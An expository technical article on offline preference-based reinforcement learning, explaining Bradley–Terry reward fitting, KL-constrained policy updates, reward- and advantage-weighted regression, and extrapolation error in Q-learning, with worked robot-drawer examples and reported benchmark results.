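# Offline preference-based reinforcement learning with weighted maximum likelihood

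## Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system from two existing records: a log of past behaviour and a set of human judgments about which of two short stretches of that behaviour was better. Reinforcement learning adjusts behaviour to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. For many tasks nobody can write down a good reward formula, so the preference-based branch infers the reward from comparisons. The offline branch trains without practice runs. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) credits Daniel Shin and Daniel Brown with the first attempt to combine the two, in 2021. Many of the experiments use simulated robots, but the same mathematics applies to a language model, where the state is the text so far and each action adds the next token (a word or a piece of one).

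### States, actions and values

Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer. At each moment the arm is in a state s (the positions of the gripper and the drawer) and takes an action a (a small movement of the gripper). A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Each action earns a reward r(s, a). The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with each later reward multiplied by an additional factor of γ, which is usually a little below 1.

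Most algorithms in the field work with averages of the return. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the subject, give the textbook definitions:

Q(s, a) = the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on

V(s) = the expected return from state s, which is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would choose

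The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

Suppose the arm earns a reward of 1 at the moment the drawer is fully open and 0 otherwise, with no discount, so that the expected return is the chance of success. When the gripper has just closed on the handle, the policy pulls straight back half the time, and the drawer opens in 90 per cent of those runs. Otherwise it pulls at a slant, and the drawer opens in 50 per cent. The Q values are 0.9 and 0.5, V is 0.7, and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. Because the advantage compares actions within one state, an action does not get a higher advantage just because it starts from a lucky position. A clumsy pull on a drawer that is already nearly open may have a Q of 0.95 and still have a negative advantage, if the other pulls available there almost never fail.

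### Training without new attempts

In online training, the arm acts with its latest policy, records what happened, updates the policy and acts again. In offline training, somebody collects the data once, using a behaviour policy μ (or a mixture of several), and the learner gets no more data before deployment.

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of this kind for the drawer task, which comes from Meta-World, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks. The dataset contains equal amounts of behaviour from four policies that succeeded in 8, 61, 76 and 91 per cent of attempts, as a stand-in for human operators of differing skill. These rates average 59 per cent, and behavioural cloning, which imitates every recorded action regardless of quality, reached 60 per cent in the paper's larger data setting. An offline learner has to beat that figure without making any new attempts.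 This may be possible because the log contains good actions as well as bad ones, and the learner can combine the good parts of different recordings.

Policies are often learned from a fixed dataset because practice is expensive or dangerous. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where deploying a half-trained policy on patients is unacceptable but hospitals already hold treatment histories. New comparisons also take work to collect, since somebody has to produce each piece of behaviour on a physical machine or in a faithful simulator before a person can judge it. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, need neither the machine nor the simulator because they replay segments from the existing log. The original judges may also be unavailable. Taranovic and colleagues collected some of their comparisons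 from ten anonymous volunteers, so another team could not later ask the same people to judge a new movement.

The drawback is that the dataset limits what can be learned. If no recording shows the drawer opening, no algorithm can reliably learn how to open it. The support of μ in a state is the set of actions to which μ gives probability above zero. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the states and actions that a target policy would visit.

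Small errors also accumulate, as Levine and colleagues illustrate with a known result about imitation. Suppose the learner has the correct action for every recorded state, errs with probability ε on similar states, and faces a task of H steps. The best possible guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead it to unfamiliar states where it keeps making more. If it can visit states under its own policy and obtain the correct actions there, the guarantee improves to Hε. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, ignoring constants, that is 10 mistakes against 0.1. Both numbers are worst cases, and the gap between them grows with H.

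### What a preference dataset contains

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes the standard setting as a large log of trajectories without rewards and a smaller set of triples (ξ₀, ξ₁, y). The segments ξ₀ and ξ₁ are short stretches of consecutive states and actions cut from the log, and y is 1 if a person preferred ξ₁, 0 if they preferred ξ₀, and 0.5 for a tie. The log need not come from an expert. Shin and colleagues allow random behaviour and behaviour recorded for other tasks.

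Studies collect comparisons in different ways. Much of this work follows *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long. The researchers chose comparisons over scores because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. The contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair. They could call two clips equal or say that they could not compare them, and the researchers dropped the pairs that contractors could not compare. Taranovic and colleagues had each volunteer judge 50 pairs on each of two tasks, and offered no tie option.

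To get from choices to numbers, nearly everyone uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(ξ) for the sum of the rewards r(s, a) over the steps of a segment. The Bradley–Terry model holds that

P(person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₀) = σ(R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₀)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal sums give 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Elo chess ratings work on the same principle, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

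Fitting the model means choosing a reward function, usually a neural network, that makes the recorded choices probable. For each triple, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If the model gave ξ₁ a probability of 0.88 and the person chose ξ₁, the loss is 0.13. If the person chose ξ₀, the loss is 2.13, and training narrows the gap between the two sums or reverses their order.

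The formula uses only differences in reward, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no prediction when the segments have equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people still make mistakes when one segment is obviously better. Under that assumption, the predicted probability that a person prefers the segment with the higher reward is 0.84 instead of 0.88 for a difference of 2, and it never exceeds 0.95.

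The model rests on the strong assumption that people add up reward step by step and give every step equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, doubt this, arguing that striking moments sway human judgment and that earlier events in a clip affect how people judge later ones. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) proposes that people judge by regret, which amounts to summing advantages instead of rewards. The drawer example shows the difference. The drawer might stay shut in two clips, with the gripper moving towards the handle in the first and away from it in the second. If only an open drawer earns reward, both sums are zero and the model predicts that either clip is equally likely to be chosen, although most people would readily pick the first.

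### Measuring distance from the recorded behaviour

An offline learner wants to improve on μ without straying far from what μ did, which requires a measure of how far one policy lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

with an integral in place of the sum when the outcomes are continuous. In words: draw outcomes from p, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under p than under q. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

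In the drawer example, μ pulls straight or at a slant with probability 0.5 each. A new policy π that pulls straight with probability 0.9 has KL(π ‖ μ) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, using natural logarithms. Reversing the arguments gives a different value, KL(μ ‖ π) ≈ 0.51. If π gives any probability to an action outside the support of μ, such as letting go of the handle and striking the drawer, then KL(π ‖ μ) is infinite. In theory, a cap on KL(π ‖ μ) therefore keeps π within the support of μ. In practice, the learner has a finite sample from μ, and an action with a tiny probability under μ may never appear in it.

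### The two-stage pipeline

The common method first fits a reward model, then trains a policy. In Shin and colleagues' algorithm, a person chooses between the two segments in each pair taken from the log, and the algorithm fits a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. The model then assigns a reward to every step in the log. The log now has the same form as an ordinary offline dataset, so any existing offline algorithm can train a policy on it.

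The approach is appealing because its two kinds of data supply different information. Kang and colleagues describe the trajectories as carrying information about how the world responds to actions, and the comparisons as carrying information about what the task is. Comparisons are scarce, so a small number must be used to label a large log. In one maze experiment, Shin and colleagues used 15 comparisons to label a million recorded steps. The theory also separates fitting the reward from learning the policy. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) starts from an algorithm for the case in which the learner sees a numerical total for each trajectory. It adapts the algorithm to comparisons by replacing squared-error regression with logistic regression in the reward fit, and leaves the policy-learning part unchanged.

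Kang and colleagues object that a single number per step may be too limited to express what people want, and that a policy trained separately can exploit mistakes in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had observed the second problem in 2017. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training and added none while the policy kept playing. The resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the video game Pong but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. They concluded that feedback has to arrive throughout training. Their test was not fully offline, because the policy was still generating new behaviour that was absent from the reward model's data. A fully offline learner generates no new behaviour, but its training can still require scores for inputs unlike anything in the data.

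### Two kinds of out-of-distribution query

An out-of-distribution query occurs when a learned model scores an input unlike those it was trained on. In offline learning from comparisons, such queries arise in two places, with different causes.

Unseen actions cause trouble when the algorithm learns Q. Many algorithms do so through a recursion,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over every action a′ possible there, including actions that nobody recorded. For those the network's output is a guess. Guesses err in both directions, and the maximum selects the ones that err upwards. Say that every recorded pull on the drawer was slow, and that the network assigns a violent jerk a value of 1.3, although no chance of success can exceed 1. The recursion copies the inflated figure into the value of the step before, then into the step before that,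 and the policy learns to jerk. An arm in online training would try the jerk, fail, and record the failure. Offline, nothing ever contradicts the 1.3.

Scoring single steps is a separate difficulty, which arises even if every step is in the log. The reward model was trained on comparisons of whole segments, 64 steps long in the main manipulation experiments of Taranovic and colleagues, and the loss constrained only the sum over each segment. The policy stage then uses the same model to score one step at a time. Consider a five-step segment with a total reward of 2, compared with a segment whose total is 0. The five rewards might be 0.4 each, or 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, or 5, −3, 0, 0, 0. All of these give the same preference probability, 0.88, so the comparison cannot distinguish them, yet each would lead the policy to value different actions. Further comparisons that share some of the steps narrow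 the options but may not settle the matter. For example, if the arm swung its elbow out in exactly the recordings where it gripped the handle firmly, no comparison of the recordings can show which movement deserved the credit.

Weighted maximum likelihood addresses the problem of unseen actions. It trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that a learned value or reward function rates highly, so the policy update needs no score for any action outside the log. The step that learns the value function must also avoid scoring unseen actions, or inflated scores will distort the weights. The method does not by itself solve the problem of assigning credit to single steps. The usual weight on a recorded action still comes from a one-step score, so if the model wrongly credits an elbow movement for opening a drawer, the policy will learn to copy that movement more closely.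 In the ten manipulation tasks of Taranovic and colleagues, with 500 comparisons and the simpler of their two network designs, policies weighted by single-step scores succeeded 67 per cent of the time on average, against 78 per cent for policies weighted by the score of the whole segment.

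## Weighted maximum likelihood, from reward weights to advantage weights (2007–2019)

Weighted maximum likelihood came out of robotics, where researchers wanted a robot arm to improve from its own movements without sudden changes in behaviour. Between 2007 and 2019, researchers went from weighting each recorded action by a transformed reward to weighting it by an exponentiated advantage, and from collecting new practice runs to using logs that others had recorded. Implicit Q-learning and many preference-based methods later used the resulting formula.

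### Reward-weighted regression

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted robot arms to learn the motor commands that move the hand along a desired path. Each command received an immediate reward, and the distribution of states did not depend on the policy. They considered gradient methods too slow for learning on a running robot, and random search too likely to produce commands unsuitable for a physical robot. They instead used expectation–maximisation (EM), a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden information and refitting a model to that estimate. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton had adapted EM to reinforcement learning in 1997.

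The method needs positive rewards, because it treats them like probabilities. A function u converts each reward r into a positive number without changing which policy is best. Each round then has two steps:

E-step: q(i) = u(rᵢ) / Σ u(rⱼ)

M-step: choose the policy π that maximises Σ q(i) log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The E-step gives each sampled action a weight proportional to its converted reward, and the M-step fits the policy by maximum likelihood using those weights. Suppose a robot arm in one position tries torques of 10, 12 and 16, and the converted rewards are 1, 2 and 5. The weights are then 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. If the policy is a Gaussian (a bell curve over torques), its new mean is the weighted average, 14.25, whereas plain imitation would give 12.67. When the mean is a linear function of features of the state, the M-step becomes a weighted least-squares problem with an exact solution.

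By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the expected converted reward is at least the weighted log-likelihood plus terms that do not depend on the new policy. The E-step makes the two sides equal at the current policy, so a new policy that raises the weighted log-likelihood must also raise the expected converted reward.

Peters and Schaal started from random movements and then let each simulated arm practise with its own policy, adding noise for exploration. After about two hours of training, a three-joint arm produced commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. A seven-joint arm trained for about six hours and followed the path nearly as well, although its commands were further from the optimum.

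The procedure was online, since every round used new samples. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) later proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that repeating it leads to an optimal policy without function approximation, that is, when the policy is represented exactly rather than by a network or other fitted function. Their proof assumes that the learner samples a new batch with its current policy each round, so it does not extend to offline training.

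### A limit on the distance from the data

Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (REPS), reached a similar update from a different starting point. They noted that the usual reinforcement learning objective, maximising expected return, does not involve the data, so a learner that follows it literally may abandon a state merely because the log contains only bad actions there. REPS maximises expected reward while keeping the new policy's state–action distribution within a KL divergence of ε from the observed distribution.

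In the solution, the probability of an action is proportional to its observed frequency multiplied by exp(δ/η), where η acts as a temperature. The term δ is the reward plus the expected value of the next state minus the value of the current state, so it resembles an advantage. The user chooses only ε, and the algorithm finds η and the value function together by minimising a convex function, for which any local minimum is also a global minimum.

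In their simulated table-tennis test, REPS learned to choose among ready-made strokes, and its success depended heavily on the starting data. When the starting policy hit the ball successfully about 24 per cent of the time, learning could stall at about 39 per cent, even though REPS could collect new samples. With a better starting policy, it reached as much as 59 per cent.

### Deriving the exponential weight

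*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gave the derivation in the form that most later work uses. It starts from the known identity that the expected return of π minus that of μ equals the average advantage A, relative to μ, of π's actions over the states that π visits. Because those states are unknown before π runs, the paper substitutes the states that μ visited, which is a good approximation only while the two policies remain close.

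The problem is now to choose π so as to maximise the expected advantage, subject to an average KL(π ‖ μ) of at most ε and to the probabilities in each state summing to 1. For one state, the Lagrangian is

L = Σ π(a | s) A(s, a) + β [ε − Σ π(a | s) log(π(a | s) / μ(a | s))] + α [1 − Σ π(a | s)]

The multiplier β is the price of moving away from μ, and α enforces the sum of 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a | s) to zero gives

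A(s, a) − β log(π(a | s) / μ(a | s)) − β − α = 0

Solving for π, and using the sum of 1 to eliminate α, gives

π*(a | s) = μ(a | s) exp(A(s, a) / β) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ μ(a | s) exp(A(s, a) / β)

The best policy within the limit is the behaviour policy with each probability multiplied by an exponential weight, then rescaled. A tight limit ε corresponds to a large β. Since the same β applies to every state, π* moves far from μ where the advantages differ widely and stays close to it where all actions are about equally good. Methods that train a policy directly on comparisons later rearranged the same equation to solve for the reward or the advantage.

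A learner still cannot use π* directly, because it usually does not know μ. It can train a network π_θ, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters, to come as close to π* as possible by minimising KL(π* ‖ π_θ). Only one part of that divergence depends on θ, namely −Σ π*(a | s) log π_θ(a | s). Substituting the formula for π* turns the sum into an average over actions drawn from μ, and the log already is a set of actions drawn from μ. The final objective is to

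maximise Σ exp(A(s, a) / β) log π_θ(a | s) over the recorded pairs (s, a)

The sum uses only recorded actions and does not include probabilities under μ. If every pair has a weight of 1, the sum reduces to the behavioural cloning objective, as Yin and Abbeel (2024) point out in *Offline Imitation Learning Through Graph Search and Retrieval*.

The exact projection divides each weight by Z(s), but Peng and colleagues omit this step. That gives extra importance to states with a large Z(s), where some recorded action was much better than average. This makes no difference if the network can match π* in every state, but a smaller network will fit the states with a large Z(s) better at the expense of the rest.

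### Three actions and two temperatures

Suppose a state has three actions, which μ chooses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their advantages are −1, 0 and 2.5. The average advantage under μ is zero, as it must be by definition.

| | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights exp(A/β) | 0.37, 1, 12.18 | 0.82, 1, 1.65 |
| New policy | 0.06, 0.10, 0.83 | 0.39, 0.29, 0.32 |
| Expected advantage | 2.02 | 0.40 |
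| KL(π* ‖ μ) | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Effective sample size | 28% | 92% |

At β = 1 the new policy chooses the best action 83 per cent of the time. At β = 5 it still chooses the worst action most often, because μ did and the weights are too similar to reverse the order. A fourth action with μ = 0 would still have probability zero, even if a value network gave it an advantage of 1,000, because the new probability is proportional to μ multiplied by an exponential. This is why, in the drawer example, the closed form excludes the violent jerk that no recording contains.

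Selective copying uses less of the data. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates how many equally weighted examples would be as informative as the weighted ones. It equals the number of examples when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. With 1,000 recorded actions in the proportions of μ, the effective size is about 284 at β = 1 and 916 at β = 5. At β = 1, the 200 recordings of the third action account for 83 per cent of the total weight, so noise in those recordings strongly affects the policy.

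Repeating the update on the same log does not avoid this problem. If the advantages stay the same, a second round multiplies each probability by exp(A/β) again, which gives the same policy as one round with the temperature β halved. The expected advantage rises, and the effective sample size usually falls.

### Weighted copying of other people's logs

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*, applied exponential advantage weights to fixed logs a year before Peng and colleagues published their method. They wanted to learn from recordings of people playing a video game, where the probability that a player would choose each action is unknown. Many methods for reusing old data need that probability because they multiply each sample by the ratio π/μ, but the weighted log-likelihood can be computed without it.

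They also proved that, with exact advantages, π* is at least as good as μ from every starting state, because π* shifts probability only towards actions with higher advantages.

Wang and colleagues ran one of their tests in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with current speed as the reward. The log contained ten races driven by a reliable hand-written rule and ten with random steering. Like several later papers, theirs writes the weight with an inverse temperature, so its settings of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 correspond to β = 4, 2, 1.33 and 1. Plain imitation scored 2,710, and the weighted policy scored 5,583, 6,832, 7,670 and 9,492 as β fell. A policy-gradient method with similar settings did better at β = 4, scoring 6,396, but reached only 7,152 at β = 1. The weighted policy's score was still rising at the smallest β tested, so the experiment does not show when more selective copying stops helping.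 The log was also an easy case for a method that filters out bad actions, because half of the races used random steering.

Wang and colleagues used the same approach to train an agent for King of Glory, a multiplayer battle game popular in China, on millions of replay files from human players. In a proprietary test, they found that the agent reached the level of an experienced human player in one-on-one games.

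### Advantage-weighted regression

The algorithm of Peng and colleagues, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), consists of two regressions that repeat in turn. In its online form, each iteration runs as follows:

1. Collect about 2,000 steps with the current policy and add them to a replay buffer, a store that keeps the 50,000 most recent steps.
2. Fit V(s) by least squares to the returns R that followed each recorded state.
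3. Fit the policy by maximising log π(a | s) · exp((R − V(s)) / β) over the buffer.

For offline training, the fixed dataset takes the place of the buffer and the collection step disappears.

The value V(s) in the exponent is the baseline, the main difference from reward-weighted regression, which in its later form used exp(R/β). The baseline matters because AWR omits Z(s) and fits one network to all states. Normalizing by Z(s) would cancel the baseline, which is the same for every action in a state. Suppose the good pull on the closed drawer has a return of 0.9 where the average is 0.7, and a clumsy pull on a nearly open drawer has a return of 0.95 where the average is 0.99. At β = 0.05, the weights without a baseline are e¹⁸ and e¹⁹, so the clumsy pull counts almost three times as much. With a baseline, they are about 55 and 0.45.

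The value function also lets AWR compare actions taken in similar but not identical states. Yin and Abbeel note that in real continuous control each recorded observation is unique, so each state has only one recorded action and no other to rank it against. A network V(s) that varies smoothly pools the returns of neighbouring states, so each action's return can be compared with returns from similar states. If the network memorised every return, all the advantages would be zero and AWR would reduce to plain imitation.

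The baseline also removes the effect of the arbitrary level of rewards learned from comparisons. When recordings have equal length, adding a constant to every reward changes R and V by the same amount, so the weights stay the same. Doubling every reward changes the weights in the same way as halving β, so a temperature is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. For this reason, Wang and colleagues divided the advantages by their average size.

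Replay lets AWR learn from data collected by all its recent policies. μ is then a mixture of those policies, and V estimates their average value. In Peng and colleagues' tests, small buffers made training unstable, while large buffers made it steadier but slower, because μ changed slowly and the KL penalty kept the new policy close to μ.

Exponentials of noisy advantage estimates can become very large, so Peng and colleagues clipped the weights at 20, which keeps any single step from dominating a training batch. They used β = 0.05 in all experiments, so an action reached the maximum weight at an advantage of only 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15. AWR gives every action above that advantage the same weight, and the fitted policy therefore no longer approximates the exact π*.

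The average final returns below are from standard simulated locomotion tasks, with online data collection and five training runs per method. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a widely used online algorithm that learns a Q function.

| Task | Reward-weighted regression | AWR | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 | 5,067 | 5,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 9,136 | 9,297 |
| Hopper | 605 | 3,405 | 2,769 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 4,996 | 8,048 |
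| Walker2d | 406 | 5,813 | 5,805 |

AWR came close to SAC on most tasks but fell well short on the humanoid. The gap between AWR and reward-weighted regression reflects several changes at once. When Peng and colleagues removed components from AWR one at a time, replay and the baseline mattered most. Reward-weighted regression matched AWR when a simulated dog had to copy a recorded trot, with both scoring 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on a humanoid cartwheel it scored 0.03 and AWR scored 0.78.

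### Results on static datasets

Peng and colleagues also tested AWR offline. For each task, they recorded a million steps from a policy trained with SAC and trained AWR on these alone. AWR matched or exceeded the policy that produced the data, and performed about as well as BCQ and BEAR, which are more complicated algorithms designed for offline use. Plain imitation often beat the standard Q-learning methods on the same data. These datasets favoured imitation because each came from a single trained policy.

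*D4RL* (2020), a set of offline benchmarks, covered a wider range. It reports that methods that stay close to the data, including AWR, did well on narrow datasets such as those from locomotion and traffic control. Data from undirected behaviour were harder to learn from, and most methods struggled with a large maze. On locomotion datasets with equal amounts of expert and mediocre behaviour, the algorithms scored about the same as on mediocre data alone in all but one task. This result is awkward for the idea of selective copying, because a method that picks out the good half should do well on such data.

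The way AWR measures advantage may partly explain the maze results. The return R reflects what happened when μ continued after the action. Suppose that in one recording the agent reaches a junction and then takes a wrong turn, while in another it starts at the junction and reaches the goal. The steps leading to the junction in the first recording receive a low return, even though they are the first half of a good route. Connecting the two halves requires a value function that estimates the value of the best continuation in the data instead of the average one. Implicit Q-learning aimed to learn such a function.

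Using a single recorded return also gives extra weight to lucky outcomes. The exact formula uses an action's average return, but a log usually contains only one outcome. For example, two actions might both have an average return of 0.5, with one always yielding 0.5 and the other yielding 0 or 1 with equal chance. If V = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the safe action always gets a weight of 1. The risky action gets a weight of 7.39 or 0.14, which averages 3.76, so AWR copies it almost four times as strongly for no gain in expected return. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that using a single run biases the weights, but report that it worked well in their experiments. They also blended observed rewards with value estimates to reduce noise, which lessens the effect. *D4RL* lists random outcomes, such as those in healthcare and finance, among the properties that its benchmark does not explore in depth, so good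 scores on it provide little evidence of how serious the bias would be in those fields.

### Where the guarantee stops

The exact policy π* gives probability only to actions in the support of μ, but the network that approximates it can give probability to actions outside it. This is because the two KL divergences in the derivation run in opposite directions. KL(π ‖ μ) becomes infinite if π gives probability to an action outside the support of μ, whereas KL(π* ‖ π_θ), which trains the network, becomes infinite only if the network gives zero probability to an action that π* can take. A network of limited flexibility therefore spreads its probability over all the good actions and whatever lies between them.

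If an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, half of the highly weighted steering commands may lie close to −1 and half close to +1. The best-fitting single Gaussian then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Its most probable command steers straight at the obstacle, and 38 per cent of its samples fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where the log contains no commands. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple test of this type, in which a car between two endpoints earns a reward for reaching either. Policies with a single peak tended to leave the car where it was.

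Chen and colleagues conclude that weighted regression does not always avoid unseen actions, although it was meant to. In offline AWR this does harm only at deployment, because neither regression uses actions drawn from the fitted policy. The harm is greater in algorithms that evaluate Q at actions sampled from that policy, because unreliable scores for actions between the peaks then affect training. Chen and colleagues instead model the recorded behaviour with a diffusion model, a flexible generator better known for producing images. They draw candidate actions from it and choose among them with the exponential weights. *Learning on One Mode* (2024) fits one Gaussian to a single highly rewarded peak, and *GEM* (2026) gives the policy several Gaussian components while keeping clipped exponential weights. A network that chooses from a fixed list of options, as a language model does, cannot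 average two options into a third, but it can still give a little probability to options absent from the data.

The new policy may also reach states that μ did not visit, and a more flexible network does not solve this problem. The constraint in AWR compares actions only at states that μ visited, so elsewhere the network has no logged actions to copy and extrapolates. REPS limits the joint distribution over states and actions, so its exact solution also restricts the states. In AWR, small differences can add up, because the KL divergence between whole runs is the sum of the divergences at each step. If every state resembled the three-action example at β = 5, with a divergence of about 0.04, a run of 100 steps would have a divergence of about 4. A typical run of the new policy would then be about 60 times more probable under the new policy than under μ.

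Wang and colleagues prove that π* is at least as good as μ in every state, but this guarantee also weakens when a network replaces the exact policy. Their bound for that case subtracts a penalty that grows with the network's error. The result can be negative, in which case the bound allows the trained policy to be worse than μ. The bound also measures the error at the states π* would visit, whereas their algorithm, like AWR, trains on the states in the log.

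## Errors on unseen actions and implicit Q-learning (2019–2021)

Q-learning can combine the good first half of one recording with the good second half of another, which advantage-weighted regression cannot do. However, the maximum in Q-learning's target may select an action that does not appear in the data. Researchers measured how much this harms learning from a fixed dataset and tried several remedies, including implicit Q-learning (IQL), which many preference-based methods later adopted.

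### How one overestimate spreads

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) describes a problem with two states and two actions that fits the drawer example. Pulling the closed drawer opens it and earns a reward of 1. Pushing the open drawer closes it and earns 0. Pulling the open drawer leaves it open and also earns 0. The log contains only the two useful steps, pulling the closed drawer and pushing the open one, and γ is 0.9. Repeating these two steps is optimal and earns 1 on every second step, so the true value of pulling the closed drawer is 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

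Q-learning estimates this value with the recursion

Q(closed, pull) = 1 + 0.9 · max{Q(open, push), Q(open, pull)}

The log contains no pull on an open drawer, so a network has to extrapolate Q(open, pull) from the logged pull on the closed drawer. The table shows the estimate of Q(closed, pull) after repeated updates, starting from zero, for three ways of handling the missing action.

| Updates | Recorded actions only | Unseen pull valued the same as the recorded pull | Unseen pull valued 20% higher |
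|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 3.43 | 6.51 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 5.24 | 9.95 | 574 |
| Limit | 5.26 | 10 | none |

If the network assigns both pulls the same value, the estimate settles at 10, nearly twice the true value. The policy then pulls the open drawer (valued at 10) instead of pushing it (valued at 9), and never earns another reward. If the network overestimates the unseen pull by 20 per cent, each update multiplies the previous estimate by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and adds 1, so the estimate grows without limit. Any overestimate of more than about 11 per cent has this effect, because it more than cancels the discount.

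In the original example, Fujimoto and colleagues also applied an older method that keeps unseen actions out of the target. It learned the correct values for both recorded steps but still failed, because it compared all actions when choosing what to do and picked the unseen one. An offline algorithm therefore has to handle unseen actions both when it learns values and when it turns them into a policy.

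### Extrapolation error in experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues used the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that a value network gives to state–action pairs missing from the data. The most obvious cause is that the network has not been trained on those pairs. In a random environment, a small dataset also misrepresents where each action tends to lead. Training samples steps in proportion to how often they occur in the dataset, so the network may fit common actions well but be inaccurate for the actions that the new policy tends to choose.

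The experiments tested DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), in which one network learns Q and another learns to output the action with the highest Q. The main task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. The first log held a million steps from the whole training run of another DDPG agent, with heavy noise added to its actions to widen coverage. The second held a million steps from a fully trained agent. The third grew as two DDPG agents trained on it side by side, but only one acted in the simulator.

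On all three logs, the offline agent, which learned only from logged data, did much worse than the agent that collected the data. The side-by-side test isolates the cause best, because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data and the gap still appeared in every trial. Only the agent collecting the data could try the actions it overrated and correct their values. On the log from the trained expert, the offline agent's value estimates diverged and it quickly abandoned the expert's actions, although copying them would have been enough to do well.

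How badly an algorithm fails depends on how well the data covers the possible states and actions. On two small problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, 5,000 random steps gave enough coverage for ordinary DDPG to learn offline. Algorithms can also fail when there are only a few possible actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on Atari games, where an agent picks one of a few joystick moves, using data recorded by a single policy. The algorithms did worse than that policy, and those with stable value estimates performed best.

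### Constraining the policy

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions. In each state the model generates ten actions, another network shifts each of them slightly, and the algorithm takes the one with the highest Q, both in the learning target and when acting. BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on all three logs. It also beat the demonstrator on a fourth log of 100,000 expert steps, in which 30 per cent of the actions were random and the rest were noisy. Plain imitation did better than BCQ only on the clean expert data.

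They proved that, in a deterministic environment with values stored in a table instead of a network, restricting the maximum to recorded actions gives a policy at least as good as μ from every recorded state, as long as the log consists of whole trajectories. They also tried a remedy that needs no model of the recorded actions. They trained a policy to choose actions to which four or ten separate Q networks gave similar values. The values became stable, but the policy still chose actions unlike the expert's and performed worse than BCQ.

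A model of μ causes problems if training later continues online. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, showed this on a simulated running robot with a log of 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker runs. BEAR, an offline method that also models the recorded behaviour, performed well at first but improved very slowly with new experience. Its model fitted the data less and less well as new runs arrived, which made the constraint too strict. Loosening the constraint reduced performance at the start of online training.

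Their own algorithm, advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC), has no behaviour model. It keeps the policy step of advantage-weighted regression but replaces the recorded returns with a learned Q, which it trains as follows:

Q step: fit Q(s, a) to r + γ Q(s′, a′), where the current policy supplies a′

The recursion uses old data more efficiently. In the running-robot test, methods based on recorded returns, including advantage-weighted regression, needed about ten times as much experience. But the action a′ comes from the fitted policy, so AWAC reduces queries about unseen actions without eliminating them.

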